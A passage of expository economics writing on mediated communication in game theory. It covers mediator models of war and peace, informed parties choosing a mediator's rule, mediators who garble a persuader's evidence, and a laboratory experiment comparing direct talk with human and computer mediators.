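An impartial mediator may still want a particular outcome, such as peace. Hörner, Morelli and Squintani modelled such a mediator in 2015, and *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) describes a simplified version. Two sides dispute a resource worth 100. Each is strong or weak and knows only its own strength. If they fight, the resource shrinks to 70. Equally matched sides then get 35 each, while a strong side facing a weak one gets all 70. The mediator knows only the odds that a side is strong, cannot enforce anything, and wants to make peace as likely as possible. She can propose a division, which either side may reject,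 or refuse to mediate, which means war.

If each side is strong with probability one half, her best rule is as follows.

| Reports | Mediator's response |
|---|---|
| Both weak | 50 each |
| One strong, one weak | 70 to the strong side and 30 to the weak with probability 5/8, otherwise 50 each |
| Both strong | 50 each with probability 1/2, otherwise she refuses to mediate |

War follows only when both sides are strong and she refuses, so peace has a probability of 7/8.

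A weak side expects 43.75 if it is honest. If it claims to be strong, it does better against a weak opponent but risks a war it will lose, so it again expects 43.75. A strong side offered 50 has a 3/7 chance of facing a weak opponent and a 4/7 chance of facing a strong one. War would bring it 3/7 × 70 + 4/7 × 35 = 50, so it is just willing to accept. If a strong side claimed to be weak and then rejected every offer, it would expect 52.5, the same as if it were honest and obedient.

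The mediator achieves this by hiding each side's strength from the other. If a strong side knew that its opponent was weak, it would never accept 50. If the mediator could not hide this, her best rule would bring peace 80 percent of the time. She also has to be willing to walk away, because otherwise every weak side would claim to be strong. Casella and colleagues report that in Hörner, Morelli and Squintani's model, an arbitrator who could impose a division would do no better than this mediator. They also report Fey and Ramsay's finding that mediation cannot improve on direct talk when each side's secret is its own cost of fighting, which does not affect what the other side would get from a war.

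### When an informed player chooses the mediator

Parties to a dispute often choose the mediator themselves, and may already know how strong their case is when they do. In *Informed communication equilibrium*, Koessler and Skreta (2026) let one player choose any rule for the mediator after learning her private information. The other players see which rule she chose and may draw conclusions about her information from it.

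They prove that she can sustain a communication equilibrium if and only if, under some belief the others could hold about her type, the game without communication has an equilibrium that gives none of her types more than the mediated outcome does.

The proof is short. If the mediator proposes an unexpected rule, the players can all ignore its messages, since none of them gains by paying attention when the others don't. Play then goes on as if there were no mediator, so an unexpected rule need not bring her more than silence would. Conversely, she can always choose a rule that sends the same message whatever anyone reports, so no outcome survives if some type of mediator would gain from silence under every belief. The informed prosecutor's case needed a subtler standard, interim optimality, because a judge can't ignore proof as she can a recommendation.

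If the best policy is 0.25, the lobbyist wants 0.5, which is what the politician would choose with no information. He would therefore refuse the mediator if the politician kept her prior after a refusal. But if she took the refusal as a sign that the best policy was 0, she would set policy at 0. He would then prefer the mediator in every state, so the noisy rule passes the test.

Every communication equilibrium passes this test in two important cases. The first is Corrao and Dai's setting, where the sender ranks the receiver's actions the same way in every state. In the laptop example, an average of 7/3 buyers is therefore still an equilibrium outcome when the seller chooses the platform's rule after learning which kind of laptop he has. The second is the model of war and peace. Either side can start a war on its own, so every communication equilibrium gives each side at least its payoff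 from war, and war is always an equilibrium without communication. An informed party to the conflict could therefore choose, in equilibrium, any rule that an impartial peacemaker could make work.

The informed party may still not get the rule it likes best. In one of Koessler and Skreta's examples, two states are equally likely and a sender gets 1 if the receiver takes a safe action and 0 otherwise. Without information the receiver plays safe, so a sender who chose the rule before learning the state would reveal nothing. If the sender already knows the state, full revelation, which gives him 0, is also an equilibrium, because the receiver can treat silence as a sign of one particular state and act on that.

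The two kinds of choice can differ when several people act. In another of Koessler and Skreta's examples, a promoter is of type A with probability 3/4 and otherwise of type B, and three firms decide whether to adopt her technology. Type A gets 3 if the first firm adopts, and type B gets 1 if it does not, except that some combinations of decisions give the promoter a large loss whatever her type. The first firm adopts only if it thinks the probability of type A is below 1/2.

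If the promoter chooses the mediator's rule before learning her type, the best rule uses the costly combinations to punish false reports. It gives type A an average of 1 and type B nothing, or 0.75 overall. Once she knows her type, that rule fails because at least one type gains by refusing it, whatever the firms infer from the refusal. If they think type A is unlikely, the first firm adopts and type A gets 3 instead of 1. If they think type A is likely, the first firm stays out and type B gets 1 instead of 0. If the first firm is indifferent and randomizes, at least one type still gains, whatever the odds. The only payoffs that withstand such refusals are 0 for type A and 1 for type B, for an average of 0.25. An impartial outsider could run the first rule, but an informed promoter cannot credibly choose it.

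A player can also be protected from bad devices if whoever chooses the device has a stake in the game. Koessler and Skreta describe a two-player game with no private information whose only equilibrium gives each player 4. A device that makes random recommendations can lead both players to follow them and receive an average of only 3 each. A player who chose the device would choose not to use this one.

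### Mediators who blur a persuader's evidence

Some intermediaries receive evidence rather than claims, but can weaken it before passing it on. Kosenko (2020), in *Mediated Persuasion*, studies a sender who chooses a disclosure rule, a mediator who can garble the resulting signals, and a receiver who sees only the garbled version. By Blackwell's theorem, garbling a given rule never helps someone who decides alone, so the receiver can gain from the mediator only if the prospect of garbling leads the sender to choose a better rule.

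This can happen in the trial. Suppose the prosecutor's results pass through a laboratory supervisor, who sees which rule the prosecutor chose and can blur any result. In this invented example, the supervisor values a just conviction at 3, a wrongful one at −7 and an acquittal at 0, so he favours conviction only when the probability of guilt is at least 0.7. Under the prosecutor's usual rule, the judge would convict 300 guilty defendants and 300 innocent ones, which the supervisor thinks is much worse than acquitting everybody. He can therefore mix all the results together, which leaves the judge's estimate of the probability of guilt at 0.3, and the judge acquits everybody.

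To keep the supervisor from blurring the test, the prosecutor must choose a rule that convicts, per 1,000 defendants, the 300 who are guilty and at most 128 who are innocent. Convictions then fall from 600 to 428, and correct verdicts rise from 700 to 872. The judge gains because the supervisor is stricter than she is, even though he can only destroy information. If he wanted only acquittals, he would blur every test, and correct verdicts would fall back to 700.

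A mediator may also have evidence of her own. In *Mediated (Anti)Persuasive Communication*, Murra-Anton and Serrano (2023) describe a sponsor who wants the public to approve a bill, and a news organisation that shares the public's interests and does its own imperfect research. The bill is good or bad with equal probability. Suppose the public's payoff is 0.5 from approving a good bill, −1 from approving a bad one, and 0 from rejecting either. Without the news organisation, the sponsor recommends every good bill and half the bad ones, and the public gains nothing on average.

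Now suppose the organisation's research is right 80 percent of the time in either state. If the sponsor does not expect the organisation to intervene, it can recommend approval only when he recommends it and its own research agrees. The public then gets 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15.

If the sponsor does expect it, he adjusts. Murra-Anton and Serrano prove that in every equilibrium the public gets exactly what it would get from the organisation's research alone, which here is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. In one such equilibrium, the organisation ignores the sponsor altogether. To help the public, the research must now be right more than two thirds of the time, rather than only slightly more often than a coin toss, as when the sponsor is surprised. Otherwise the public would do better to reject the bill than to act on the research.

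Kosenko's mediator responds to a rule the sender has already chosen, while Murra-Anton and Serrano's sponsor and news organisation choose at the same time. This difference in timing may explain why a mediator with no evidence of her own can help the judge but not the voters.

### Mediated conflict in the laboratory

Casella and colleagues had people play the game of war and peace in twelve sessions of twelve, mostly undergraduates at Columbia University and Barnard College. The chance of being strong was 1/2 in half the sessions and 1/3 in the other half. Players met a new, anonymous opponent each round. For 20 rounds, they sent each other messages directly and then stated their demands. For another 20, they sent confidential messages to a computer mediator, which followed the best rule from the theory and displayed that rule on a screen in the room. Half the sessions had direct talk before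 the computer mediator and half had it after. In other rounds, one participant acted as mediator and earned 60 for a successful proposal, 40 for refusing to mediate and 20 for a proposal that a player rejected.

When the chance of being strong is 1/3, the best rule conceals nothing. The computer proposes 50 each to two weak players, proposes 70 and 30 to a mixed pair three quarters of the time, and otherwise makes no proposal. In theory, this rule leads to peace in 7/9 of cases.

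| Chance of being strong | Communication | Weak players who admitted it | Peace | Peace in the best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Direct | 31% | 57% | |
| 1/2 | Human mediator | 38% | 50% | |
| 1/2 | Computer mediator | 57% | 55% | 87.5% |
| 1/3 | Direct | 30% | 49% | |
| 1/3 | Human mediator | 49% | 40% | |
| 1/3 | Computer mediator | 64% | 46% | 78% |

Confidentiality made weak players much more honest, as the theory predicts, but it did not bring more peace. The difference between direct talk and the computer mediator was small and not statistically significant, and the human mediators did worst. They could not commit to a rule or build a reputation, which the theory treats as essential.

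Part of the shortfall came from weak players who still claimed to be strong, which made the computer more likely to refuse to mediate. More surprisingly, when the chance of being strong was 1/2, strong players who had reported honestly rejected more than a third of the 50–50 offers they received.

Strong players had good reason to reject an offer of 50. Under the mediator's best rule, a strong player is indifferent between accepting 50 and going to war when everyone is honest. If a fifth of weak players claim to be strong, the chance that the opponent is weak rises from 3/7 to 4/9, and war brings an average of 50.6, so the strong player should reject. Other strong players face the same odds and also reject. This makes accepting even worse, because a strong opponent will go to war anyway. Casella and colleagues prove that any amount of lying, however small, has this effect whenever the mediator's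 best rule relies on concealment. Even if everyone is honest, there is a second equilibrium in which strong players always reject 50.

Participants accepted these offers more often than that prediction implies. Given how often weak players lied, peace was therefore more common than in the other equilibria the experimenters found. Risk aversion doesn't seem to explain this, since the same people showed little sign of it elsewhere in the experiment. Small stakes are a better explanation, because players lost very little by making mistakes. When the chance of being strong was 1/3, strong players who claimed to be weak and then rejected the offer earned exactly as much as honest ones. Many did this, turning possible agreements into wars. Only five of the 72 people who played with a chance of 1/2 always followed the strategy behind the prediction of 87.5 percent.

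One other experiment, by Blume and co-authors, tested a mediator who adds noise to a single sender's messages. Casella and colleagues report that the mediator increased truthfulness and raised payoffs moderately, though by less than the theory predicted.

The experiment suggests that peacemakers face a choice between a rule that conceals information and one that does not. When half the players are strong, the best rule that conceals nothing should bring peace 80 percent of the time, compared with 87.5 percent under the other. Under this rule, the mediator always proposes 70 and 30 to a mixed pair, and proposes 50 each to two strong players one time in five. A strong player offered 50 then knows that the opponent also claimed to be strong, and strictly prefers to accept if other strong players do, so a few lies do not cause the agreement to collapse. Casella and colleagues did not test this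 rule.
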